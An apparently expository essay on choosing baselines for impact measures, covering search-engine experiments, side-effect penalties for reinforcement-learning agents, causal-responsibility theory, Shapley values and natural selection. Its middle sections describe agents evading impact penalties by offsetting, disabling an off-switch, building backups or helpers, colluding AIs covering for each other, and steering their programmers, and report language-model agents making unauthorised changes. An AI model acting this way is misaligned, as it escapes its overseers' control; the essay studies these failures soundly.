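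Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, in *An engine not a camera*, estimated a lower limit on this power for Google and Bing. Their browser extension, Powermeter, hid each results page for about 40 milliseconds while it picked an arrangement at random. It could leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, hide the shopping boxes, hide both the shopping boxes and the adverts, or hide both and make a swap. From September 2023 to January 2024 they recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 volunteers and kept 45,625 of those clicks. Nearly 99% were on Google.

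Moving Google's first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by 63%. On searches that normally showed a shopping box, adding adverts and boxes while moving the first result down one place cut its clicks by 66%. The three researchers then considered a shopping site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of them while it is among the top two results. Assuming a slightly smaller effect for the second result, they estimated that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

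These figures depend on the assumption that how one search page is arranged does not affect what people do in their next search. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore kept the changes small, and volunteers in a trial run gave no sign of noticing them. The European Commission had to stop an earlier experiment on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

Powermeter's extension changes only how Google's results appear, while Google's algorithm still finds and ranks the pages. In this experiment, "without" therefore means without the current arrangement of results, so the baseline is a nearby alternative action. If Google were gone, most people would presumably use another search engine, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen then.

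A more recent experiment comes closer to switching something off. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, planned to compare ordinary Google users with people whose browsers hid the AI-written summaries above the results, and with a third group that used Google's AI mode. In their account for ProMarket, based on two weeks of searches by more than 1,000 people, clicks on unpaid links to other sites fell by 39.8% when a summary appeared, and the number of searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%. The comparison world keeps the rest of Google and removes the summaries for only one group. Publishers still wrote and designed their sites for a web in which nearly everyone else saw them, so the experiment could not measure what publishers would have done if Google had never introduced the summaries.

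## When the baseline starts: once, or afresh at every step

A baseline in which an AI's start signal fails diverges from actual history once, at a known moment. But an agent that does start may take thousands of actions, so "if it had done nothing" could mean that it never acted, or only that it skipped its latest action. The choice matters even more when designers use the impact score as a penalty, because the agent can then gain by adapting its behaviour to the baseline.

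Most work on this question comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room quickly does not want it to break a vase on the way, but cannot list every such side effect in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a general penalty from the reward at every step:

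total reward = r − β × d(s_t, s′_t)

Here r is the task reward, s_t is the state of the world after t steps, s′_t is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. N(s) is the state that follows s if the agent takes the null action, and Nᵗ(s) is the state after t null actions in a row from s. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines.

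| Baseline | Formula | Comparison world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s′_t = s₀ | The world as it was when the agent began |
| Inaction from the start | s′_t = Nᵗ(s₀) | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | s′_t = N(s_{t−1}) | The world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action |

The starting state is the only baseline that doesn't need a null action, and using it requires no prediction. If nothing in the world changes by itself, it is the same as the baseline of inaction from the start.

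### Interference and offsetting

In one of the paper's test environments, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. To see what each baseline rewards, suppose the vase breaks at step 4 if the agent leaves it alone, and at step 8 if the agent takes it off and then puts it back. For the first two baselines, an invented penalty subtracts 1 point for each step at which the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other. For stepwise inaction, it subtracts 1 point for each action that changes whether the vase will break.

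| What the agent does | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase alone | −17 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it off the belt | 50 | 33 | 49 |
| Takes it off, then puts it back | 37 | 46 | 48 |

When the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent does best by collecting its 50 points and then letting the vase break. The vase is broken in the comparison world, so the agent would lose a point at every remaining step if the vase stayed whole. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour offsetting. It would be much worse in an AI that had cured a disease. The cure lowers the death rate, so an AI whose impact is measured against a world without the cure could reduce its penalty by killing as many people as it had saved.

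Using the starting state as the baseline produces the right behaviour here, but for a poor reason. It penalises the agent for a breakage the agent did not cause, so even an agent with no task would save the vase. In another environment, the belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the same penalty gives the agent a reason to take the sushi away before the customer can eat it. Neither inaction baseline encourages this interference, because the customer also eats the sushi in the comparison world.

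### Tests in small grid worlds

The distance d matters as well as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues first tried unreachability, which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Their alternative, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all possible states:

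d(s_t, s′_t) = the average over all states s of max(R(s′_t, s) − R(s_t, s), 0)

In a world without chance, R(x, y) is γ raised to the number of steps on the quickest route from x to y, or zero if there is no route. The discounted version uses γ = 0.99, so a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. The undiscounted version uses γ = 1, so only permanent losses count.

The experiments mostly confirmed the predictions. With relative reachability and the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi, whereas with either inaction baseline it left the sushi alone. With the discounted version and inaction from the start, it put the vase back on the belt. Stepwise inaction avoided both faults. The undiscounted version avoided offsetting even with inaction from the start, if it counted only losses of access. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so that version did not penalise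 it, and the agent had no penalty to offset. In a third environment, the agent had to push a box out of its way without wedging it in a corner, and unreachability failed there with every baseline.

These results show that a good value of β exists, but not that a designer would find it. The researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted, and for each penalty in each environment they picked the β that performed best by a standard hidden from the agent.

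Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced access to states with the ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = the sum over all auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward for goal i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. The measure compares a with the null action ∅, so it is a form of stepwise inaction. It counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes more able to pursue almost any goal.

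They tested variants of the method in five grid worlds, with a crate, a pacing person, an off-switch, a vase on a belt and a pallet moving towards a person. Stepwise inaction produced the best outcome in all five. The variant that used the starting state as its baseline disabled the off-switch and stopped the pallet, and the one that used inaction from the start put the vase back. But none of the five worlds included a case that is difficult for stepwise inaction, in which the agent has to set in motion a delayed harm that it could later prevent.

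### Effects that arrive later

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is in mid-air, and it will keep falling whether or not the agent acts again. By the time it hits the ground, the baseline also contains a broken vase, so a simple stepwise comparison never penalises the breakage.

Turner and colleagues calculate the size of a similar error for the off-switch. Suppose the agent will be off after two steps unless it disables the switch, and its only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step it stays on. With their discount of 0.996 per step, disabling the switch now yields 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250 points. Taking the null action now yields 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference, 1 point, even though shutdown would have lost the agent nearly all of those 250 points.

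The usual fix is an inaction rollout. The agent predicts the future in which it takes the action and then does nothing, and compares it with the future in which it does nothing from now on. The dropped vase breaks in only the first future, so the agent is penalised for dropping it. This fix requires a model that can predict both futures, and the version of Turner and colleagues' agent without such a model still disabled the off-switch.

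Rollouts still miss some cases. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose the penalty for breaking the vase is 10 points. The rollout predicts the breakage when the agent opens the door, so the agent gets the penalty immediately, whatever it does next. From then on, the broken vase is the default outcome. Leaving the door open adds no further penalty, while closing it prevents the default outcome and can add another 10 points if the penalty counts changes in both directions. If the baseline is inaction from the start, an agent that closes the door gets no penalty for the vase, because the vase is whole in both the baseline and the actual world.

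The 2020 paper therefore recommends inaction from the start, although the 2018 paper had favoured stepwise inaction. Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, but a desirable one. It differs from putting the vase back on the belt because saving the vase was the purpose of the task, whereas opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. No baseline captures this distinction, so Krakovna and colleagues put it into the task reward, which the agent receives at every step while the vase is safe instead of once for the rescue. In the invented example above, any reward of more than 1 point per step for an unbroken vase would remove the gain from putting it back.

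Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a limited period and compares it with doing nothing from the start of that period. The agent would still have a reason to close the door behind it, but no reason to undo something it did years ago. Undoing an old change could do serious harm, because people may have made decisions that rely on it. Someone must choose the length of the period, and effects that arrive after it ends are not penalised.

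Stepwise inaction also works poorly for the self-driving car that would crash on a bend if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that the driving program would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would spill in the crash anyway.

### Keeping the world on course

Offsetting cancels the results of the agent's own task. A stasis incentive is broader, because it gives the agent a reason to keep the whole world on the course set by the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent as much change as possible, since even the moving hands of a clock count against it. Inaction from the start is a baseline that allows the world to change, but only as it would have without the agent.

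Suppose an AI cures a disease, and its programmers respond by planning projects they would not otherwise have started. Each project departs from the comparison world and adds to the penalty for as long as it lasts. The AI could reduce the penalty by persuading the programmers to drop their plans, or by altering their minds so that they do what they would have done without the cure. It could also cancel its butterfly effects on the weather, as the commenter on Armstrong's proposal feared. No agent in these experiments could do any of this. The danger would come from a far more capable system, particularly one whose penalty kept growing long after it had received its reward.

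Stepwise inaction gives an agent no reason to return to a course it has left, because the baseline restarts from the agent's current state at every step. But the agent can still reduce its later penalties by shrinking the future difference between acting and doing nothing. If it builds a weather-control system today, the weather tomorrow will be the same whether it acts or takes the null action, so it is penalised only when it builds the system.

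*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* gives a small example. A robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and attainable utility preservation penalises it for changing how soon it could reach a red one. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 moves but passes within three squares of the red one, and a detour that keeps further away takes 46. If the robot can temporarily block its own moves towards the red button, it pays one penalty for doing so and then takes the direct route without further charge. It never wanted to press the red button, so it has given up only options that it would not have used. The same trick works with the other two baselines. (Building a helper is another way round the penalty, and *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that it defeats every impact measure under stepwise inaction.)

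Comparing probabilities instead of outcomes, as Armstrong recommended for the weather, can hide interference. In an example from the 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. If an agent prevents every such accident but breaks the vase itself in one-ninth of the other cases, the chance of a broken vase is still 10%. The measured impact is therefore zero, although the agent has changed what happens to the vase in 20% of cases. Krakovna and colleagues would instead compare the two worlds with the same chance events in both. They do not know how to do this outside a simulation, and with real weather it would bring back the problem that the smallest disturbance leads to different storms.

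### Scoring an agent that never sees the score

These incentives arise because the agent is trying to reduce its impact score. If the score is only calculated afterwards and never used in training, the agent has no reason to put the vase back. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) rely on this separation in *SafeLife 1.0*. Their test worlds follow Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and the side-effect score measures how far it has disturbed the green patterns nearby. Their baseline is inaction from the start, and they insist that developers use the score only for testing.

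Some of these worlds contain cells that create new life at random, so a single idle run is not a reliable baseline. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore let the world run for 1,000 steps after the episode, both with and without the agent's earlier actions, and compare the average density of cells at each location. Two idle runs differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly generated cells, so a difference of that size is not evidence that the agent had an effect.

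In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained one agent with a stepwise penalty and another with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value, then scored both against a world left to develop naturally. When nothing changed by itself, the starting-state penalty kept side effects low, though it often reduced the reward. When cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. The stepwise agent did much better there, earning 111% of the reward of an agent trained without a penalty and causing 39% of its side effects. But in a task that involved removing red cells, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. They tested the agents on the levels used in training, so these results do not show how well the agents would behave on new levels.

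### Tests on language-model agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. A program replays every change the model made, starting from the initial state, and checks each against a list of changes the user authorised. In 15.2% of runs the model made at least one unauthorised change, such as forwarding one of two emails with the same subject without asking which the user meant. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

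Only the model changes anything in this simulated office, so the starting state and inaction from the start are the same baseline. The test also gives no credit for offsetting, because it checks individual changes instead of the final result. A model that cancels the wrong meeting and then recreates it has made two unauthorised changes, even if the calendar looks the same as before. The list of authorised changes specifies which effects belong to the task, which is what Krakovna and colleagues wanted the task reward to do.

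*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) starts the baseline partway through a run. In its 365 tasks, a user falsely blames an agent's correct work for a later problem, and the test checks whether the agent damages that work in response. In some tasks, the agent has built and verified the work earlier in the same session. Deleting it all would return the files to their starting state, so a baseline set at the start would show no impact. The researchers therefore compare the result with the verified state just before the accusation. They found that agents damaged work they had just completed more often than work backed by saved evidence.

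A test that detects only changes can miss lost options. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) builds worlds in which just reading something can permanently rule out a change that the agent needs to make later. Attainable utility preservation could in principle detect this loss, because it measures what the agent can still do. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty for language-model agents, using a new cautious action as the baseline at each step.

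### One month of watering

A hypothetical case shows how much the three baselines can differ when they are not used as a penalty. A robot waters a healthy plant every day for a month, and the plant is alive at the end. Without the robot, the plant would have died after a week unless somebody else had looked after it, and the chance of that was 1/64.

The robot scores 0 bits against the starting state, because the plant was alive then too. This is a sensible answer for someone who wants to know whether the plant has changed. (If the plant had been wilting at the start and had recovered, the score would be infinite, because a baseline consisting of a single definite state gives every better outcome a probability of zero.) The robot scores 6 bits against inaction from the start, which is what its owner needs to know when deciding whether a month of watering was worth paying for. It scores 0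 bits each day against stepwise inaction, because one missed watering would not have killed the plant. That is the right answer for an owner who wants to switch the robot off until tomorrow.

The 30 daily scores still add up to 0, although together the waterings saved the plant. Stepwise inaction can also overstate impact. If a robot takes a vase off a belt and puts it back ten times before the vase breaks, a stepwise comparison with rollouts records 20 changes, while a comparison with inaction from the start shows no difference because the vase is broken in both worlds.

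## Backups, replacements and shared credit

The watering robot scored 6 bits against inaction because nobody else was likely to water the plant. Suppose its owner also keeps last year's robot in a cupboard, programmed to come out and water the plant whenever the soil gets too dry. The new robot does all the watering for a month and the old one never moves. If we take away the new robot, the old one waters the plant instead and the plant lives, so the new robot scores 0 bits. Taking away only the old robot changes nothing either, so it also scores 0. Taking away both brings the chance of survival back to 1/64, so the pair scores 6 bits.

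The individual scores of zero are right for an owner deciding whether to sell one robot, and the 6 bits are right for deciding whether to sell both. But using the individual scores to limit what each robot may do causes problems.

### Two AIs that cover for each other

Stuart Armstrong was the first to notice the dangerous version of this. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, share a task and normally divide the work, but if one fails to do its part, the other does the whole job. Each is penalised for changing the world relative to what would happen if it took the null action. If Alice did nothing, Bob would do almost exactly what Alice was going to do, so Alice's measured impact is almost zero. Bob's is too, for the same reason, even though together they may change a great deal.

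Suppose the task transforms the world completely, and either AI working alone would succeed 99% of the time. With both running, success is certain. Switching off Alice lowers the chance of the transformation from 1 to 0.99, so the penalty R that Armstrong and Levinstein define is only 0.01. It is 0.01 for Bob too, but switching off both gives 1. (People who restart a failed AI shrink its measured impact in the same way.)

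The penalty also does not discourage an AI from harm that its partner is going to cause anyway. If Bob is going to wreck the world, Alice gets no penalty for helping him and may get a large one for stopping him. If Bob is going to behave, Alice gets the full penalty for wrecking the world. The penalties therefore give each AI a reason to behave well only if the other is behaving well.

An agent that starts out alone could build its own backup. This may seem to add no impact, because the two machines together take the same steps the agent would have taken by itself. But from the next task onwards, stepwise inaction compares the agent's work with a world in which the backup does it, so almost none of that work counts as impact. Measuring against inaction from the start prevents this, since an agent that never acted would have built no backup, but it also encourages offsetting. Alternatively,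 the agent could be made to count, when it builds the backup, how the backup will change its impact during later tasks. But an agent that plans to keep its impact low across tasks also has a reason to steer its programmers towards giving it less ambitious ones.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. They call this a patch for one problem and say it doesn't guarantee that there are no others. One way to apply it is to measure Alice's impact only in worlds where Bob is off.

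They use the same device to get something useful out of low-impact AIs. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if Alice supplies the correct x-coordinate and Bob the correct y-coordinate. Alice's goal and penalty apply only to worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds the laser will miss because it has no y-coordinate, so the correct x-coordinate has no impact and Alice outputs it. Bob's goal and penalty likewise apply only to worlds where Alice is off, so he outputs the correct y-coordinate, and the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme breaks down if the AIs are robots that can move around and see that the other is on, because each must then find some complicated explanation for what it sees, and nobody can predict how it will behave.

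However, a device that lets two AIs deflect an asteroid without any measured impact could also let them do something terrible without any. The table shows the measured change when both AIs are reliable, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| | Either AI is enough | Both AIs are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off Alice while Bob runs | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off Alice when Bob is already off | 1 | 0 |
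| Switch off both | 1 | 1 |

The patch replaces the top row with the middle one. This restores the penalty for a harmful plan that either AI could carry out alone, but removes it for a harmful plan that needs both. Switching off both AIs detects both kinds of plan, but doesn't give a separate figure for Alice.

### Holding the backup still

Philosophers of causation have argued about backups for decades. They call it preemption when two routes could each have produced an outcome but only one operates and the other is blocked. The new robot, for example, preempts the old one by keeping the soil wet. They call it overdetermination when both routes operate and either would have been enough. Dyrkolbotn (2017) remarks in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that the exact meaning of both terms remains elusive.

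The "but-for" test used in law fails in both patterns. Under this test, A causes B if B would not have happened but for A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example from the philosophical literature, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise, so the bottle breaks with or without Suzy's throw.

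Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of cause in 2001 to deal with such cases, and Halpern's 2015 version is the simplest. It counts an event as a cause if we can hold some variables of a causal model at their actual values so that undoing the event also undoes the outcome. The definition also leaves out anything inessential, so throwing a rock and sneezing is not a cause. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever we hold fixed.

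The same rule restores the new robot's 6 bits, and the old robot still scores 0. The old robot did not water the plant this month. If we hold that fixed and remove the new robot, the plant's chance of survival is 1/64.

The drawback of this result is that a working backup fails for no reason in the comparison world, where the soil dries out and the old robot stays in its cupboard. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* raises this doubt about the bottle, since a world where Billy throws and misses contradicts the assumption that his aim is perfect. An ordinary intervention in Pearl's sense would let the old robot respond, whereas freezing it keeps a fact that is true only because of what we are removing.

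Freezing can also reward an agent for averting a danger that it provoked. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed and take away the antidote, the victim dies, so the bodyguard counts as a cause of the victim's survival. Halpern avoids this by excluding worlds judged too abnormal, such as one where the assassin adds the poison without the antidote being there. But a world where a backup robot sits idle while the plant dies seems just as abnormal, so it is hard to exclude the assassin's world and keep the robot's.

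Freezing doesn't help when two causes both operate. Halpern imagines that company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river and company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only A is. If it takes 50, neither company is a cause by itself, but the two together are, and Halpern calls each company's dumping part of a cause. Under some later definitions, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) surveys, an event is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of events that is enough for the outcome. By that test, both companies are causes at 50 kilograms.

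The verdict also depends on which variables the model contains. If it has only the two throws and the state of the bottle, nothing distinguishes Suzy from Billy. We need extra variables for whose rock hits. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) points out that these add a new causal path, through which Suzy's hit prevents Billy's. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) shows that, under suitable assumptions about what is normal, adding a variable can change the answer from "yes" to "no" but not back. Anyone who measures an AI's impact this way therefore has to know that a backup exists and include a variable for whether it acted. Even then, checking whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large model.

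Chockler and Halpern turn the yes-or-no verdict into a number, using an earlier version of the definition that allows changes to other variables. If an event is a cause, its degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on that event. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five voters must switch before any single vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6, so they are not shares of a single whole.

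### Clamping an agent to a constant

Engineers who train many programs to work together need to know how much each one contributes. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, studied networks in which a separate learning program at each router chooses where to send packets of data. They reward each program with its "wonderful life utility":

W = G(z) − G(z with the agent's part clamped to a constant)

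Here z is a complete record of what every agent did, and G is the value of that record for the whole network. The name comes from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees his town as it would have been if he had never lived.

Clamping edits the record without working out how anyone would have reacted. For the new robot, we set its watering to zero and leave the old robot's at zero, so the plant probably dies and the new robot gets the credit. This is equivalent to freezing the backup and has the same weakness, which is that if both robots had watered the plant, neither would get any credit.

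In their main version, Wolpert and Tumer clamp both the agent's choice and everything it affects. The subtracted term then cannot depend on what the agent does, so any action that raises W raises G by the same amount. Alice's and Bob's work is interdependent, so clamping one this way clamps both, and each gets credit for the whole result. That is a good incentive, although the credit adds up to twice what they achieved. In simulations, costs were up to 32% higher when each router chose the lowest-cost path for its own packets than when the routers learned from an estimate of W.

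Wolpert and Tumer call the constant "an arbitrary fixed value" and set it to 0, so someone again has to decide what counts as doing nothing. One of their examples shows how much this choice can matter. Two routers each have one packet to send. Each can use a shared link, which costs x³ in total for x packets, or its own link, which costs 2. G is minus the total cost. Suppose the other router uses the shared link. The total cost is then 8 if our router also uses the shared link, and 1 + 2 = 3 if it uses its own.

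| What we clamp our router to | W if it uses the shared link | W if it uses its own link |
|---|---|---|
| Sending no packet | −7 | −2 |
| Using its own link | −5 | 0 |
| Using the shared link | 0 | 5 |

Switching to its own link gains the router 5 points in every row, so the constant does not affect which link it should prefer. The constant does affect how much impact we attribute to the router. Using the shared link does 7 points of damage compared with sending nothing, but 5 compared with using its own link. Sending nothing is also an odd standard for a router, whose job is to deliver packets.

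*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes an alternative called the Aristocrat utility, which compares the agent's action with its average action. If we weight the two links equally, the scores are −2.5 and 2.5. The Aristocrat utility replaces the null action with the random baseline, which depends on the list of actions.

### Averaging over the order of arrival

The Shapley value divides a total among the agents who produced it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Imagine that the agents arrive one at a time in a random order, and that each gets credit for whatever its arrival adds. If v is the value achieved by the agents present, then with two agents

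A's share = ½ × [v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

If either agent alone can achieve a value of 1, the first to arrive adds 1 and the second adds nothing. A's share is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and B's is the same. The two watering robots get 3 bits each. For Alice and Bob, the formula averages the top two rows of the earlier table, which gives ½ if either AI is enough and also if both are needed.

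Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that the Shapley value measures impact better than comparison with absence. If Newton had not invented calculus, Leibniz would still have done so, and vice versa. Comparison with absence therefore assigns each zero credit, while the Shapley value assigns each half. In another example, ten people each release a copy of a language model, and the first release alone does 10 million units of damage. Comparison with absence assigns none of the damage to any of them, whereas the Shapley value assigns 1 million units to each.

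The shares always add up to the total, but they reflect what each party could have contributed rather than what it did, so some of the credit goes to agents who contributed nothing. The old robot gets 3 bits even though it spent a month in the cupboard, and Billy gets half the blame for breaking the bottle even though his rock never touched it. When an organisation has one vacancy worth 100 units and three suitable applicants, Sempere gives the organisation 75 and each applicant 8.33, including the two who don't get the job.

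Shapley values also depend on how we group the agents. In one of Sempere's examples, a state government vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. The charity's share is 250,000. If we count the government as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000. The same arithmetic makes the Shapley value a weak penalty for an AI that can build backups. If any one of n machines would be enough, each gets 1/n of the impact, so an agent that builds 999 backups reduces its share to a thousandth.

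Sempere offers an informal proof that if everyone maximises their Shapley value for a given cost, the total will be as large as possible. Duplicated work is a counterexample. Suppose Newton and Leibniz can each work either on calculus, which is worth 1, or on a separate project worth 0.4. If Leibniz chooses calculus, Newton's Shapley value is 0.5 if he joins in and 0.4 if he takes the separate project. Newton therefore duplicates the work, and the total is 1 instead of 1.4. Comparison with absence leads to the right choice here, because the duplicate adds nothing. It can lead to the wrong choice when a project needs both people. Two of Sempere's donors can fund a joint project worth 15 or two separate projects worth 10 each. Once one donor has committed to the joint project, the other also does best on this measure by joining it, although the separate projects would have produced 20.

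The Shapley value doesn't remove the need for a baseline either. To calculate v(B), we must decide whether A is gone, idle or never built. With 20 agents, there are more than a million combinations of agents to evaluate.

### Optimisers that act through other things

Some optimisers form a chain, in which each works through the next. Suppose a village has a 1/16 chance of avoiding cholera unless its people learn to boil their water, and they learn this from a book. If the only copy had burned before anyone read it, the chance would have been 1/16, so the book scores 4 bits. The author and the printer also score 4 bits each, because the book would not have existed without both of them. These scores cannot be added to make 12 bits, since removing all three together has the same effect as removing any one. The Shapley value would give each 4/3 bits. Measured against idling, the book scores zero,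 like the bottle cap.

In the book's case, removing any one link has the same effect as removing them all. A bulldozer is different, because random use of it is destructive only thanks to the designers who made it powerful. Suppose a skilled driver works beside a house without damaging it, and someone pulling the levers at random would leave the house standing one time in 32. Against that baseline, the driver scores 5 bits for the intact house. If nobody had built the bulldozer, the house would certainly have been safe, so the driver and the machine together score 0. The formula for changing baselines divides this into two parts:

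0 = 5 + log₂((1/32)/1) = 5 − 5

The driver's skill adds 5 bits and the machine's power subtracts 5. These contributions add up correctly, but they depend on removing the driver first. If we remove the machine first, the house is safe whoever the driver is, so both contributions are zero.

An employer who wants to know how skilled the driver is should therefore remove only the last link. A neighbour who wants to know what the building work has done for the house should remove the machine as well. Going back further is possible but seldom useful, because the backup problem returns. Without this bulldozer's designers, another firm would probably have supplied a similar machine.

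For an AI with an impact penalty, the comparison world should omit everything the AI has done since it started, including any helpers and backups it has built. If it removed only the last link in the causal chain, the AI could act through a helper, and all the measured impact would be assigned to the helper. The comparison world should keep the AI's makers, because the AI did not create them. If the makers supplied Bob themselves, Alice still has almost no measured impact, so anyone who installs two AIs to cover for each other also needs to measure what happens when both are off.

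## Natural selection: what remains when selection is switched off

The makers of an AI can list the machines it has built and imagine a world without them. Natural selection has no body to remove and no output to set to zero, because it occurs whenever organisms with some inherited traits tend to leave more offspring than organisms without them. Removing the organisms would not help, because they are what selection acts on.

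The 2012 discussion of Altair's question produced three possible baselines, all random. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how genes spread, supplies a fourth.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What counts as the work of selection |
|---|---|---|
| A random clump of matter | The atoms | Everything that distinguishes an organism from a heap |
| A random genome | The length of the DNA and the cell that reads it | The order of the letters in the DNA |
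| A random subset of the mutations that occurred | The ancestors and their mutations | Which mutations the population kept |
| A population without fitness differences | The ancestors, mutation, inheritance and chance | Any bias in which mutations spread |

### Random matter, genomes and mutations

A commenter in that discussion suggested comparing how well an organism reproduces with how well a random clump of matter does. This overstates the effect of selection because it includes the origin of the first things that could reproduce. Selection can act only on things that already reproduce, so it cannot have produced the first ones.

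The random genome has a more developed theory. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) give every possible type of organism a binary label, with the shortest labels going to the fittest types. Their measure is how much shorter an organism's label is, on average, than it would be if they assigned the labels at random. It is always within 4 bits of log₂(Ω/Q), where Ω is the number of possible types and Q is the number at least as fit as the one observed. The formula log₂(Ω/Q) is Yudkowsky's original count with fitness as the preference ordering.

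A DNA sequence with ten sites, each holding one of four letters, has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible versions. If 1,024 of those are at least as fit as the actual sequence, the actual sequence scores 10 bits. This score holds only for one environment and one version of the rest of the genome, because the effect of a gene often depends on other genes. For a whole bacterium with 5 million sites, the number of possible versions has more than 3 million digits, so nobody could test a useful share of them. Random genomes also poorly represent a world without selection. As Peck and Waxman acknowledge, we could not expect an organism with a random genome to survive.

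The random-subset baseline stays closer to real history. We list every mutation that occurred in a population over some period and note which ones spread to all its members. The baseline is the average fitness of imaginary populations that each kept a random subset of the listed mutations, with every subset equally likely.

Using a random subset of mutations as the default gives each mutation an even chance of spreading, which is far too high. In a population of 10,000 organisms with one copy of each gene, a new mutation that doesn't affect fitness has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over, and otherwise it dies out. Suppose ten harmful mutations arise and none spreads. A random subset would leave out all ten with probability 1/1024, so selection scores 10 bits. But without selection, all ten would die out about 99.9% of the time, and against that default the score is only about 0.001 bits.

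### A population in which fitness does not differ

The neutral baseline keeps the organisms, their way of breeding, their mutation rate and the population size, and removes only the link between an organism's traits and its number of offspring. Chance still determines which organisms breed, so gene frequencies change at random. Biologists call this genetic drift, and it eliminates most new mutations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with an urn of coloured balls. Selection is like picking balls by colour, and switching it off is like blindfolding the picker, though a small handful will still seldom contain the same mix of colours as the urn.

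Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, turn this comparison into a number. Imagine replaying evolution many times under the same conditions, with and without selection. Let ψ(u) be the chance of result u with selection, and φ(u) the chance without it. The information that selection adds is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

D = the sum over all results u of ψ(u) × log₂(ψ(u)/φ(u))

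Take a single site with two variants, A and a, where mutation is equally likely in either direction. After many generations without selection, an organism drawn at random is equally likely to have either variant. Suppose that selection favours A and that the chance of drawing it is then 99%. The information is

0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.976 − 0.056 = 0.92 bits.

The divergence would be 1 bit if selection made A certain and 0 if selection made no difference, so it avoids the odd zero point of average optimisation power.

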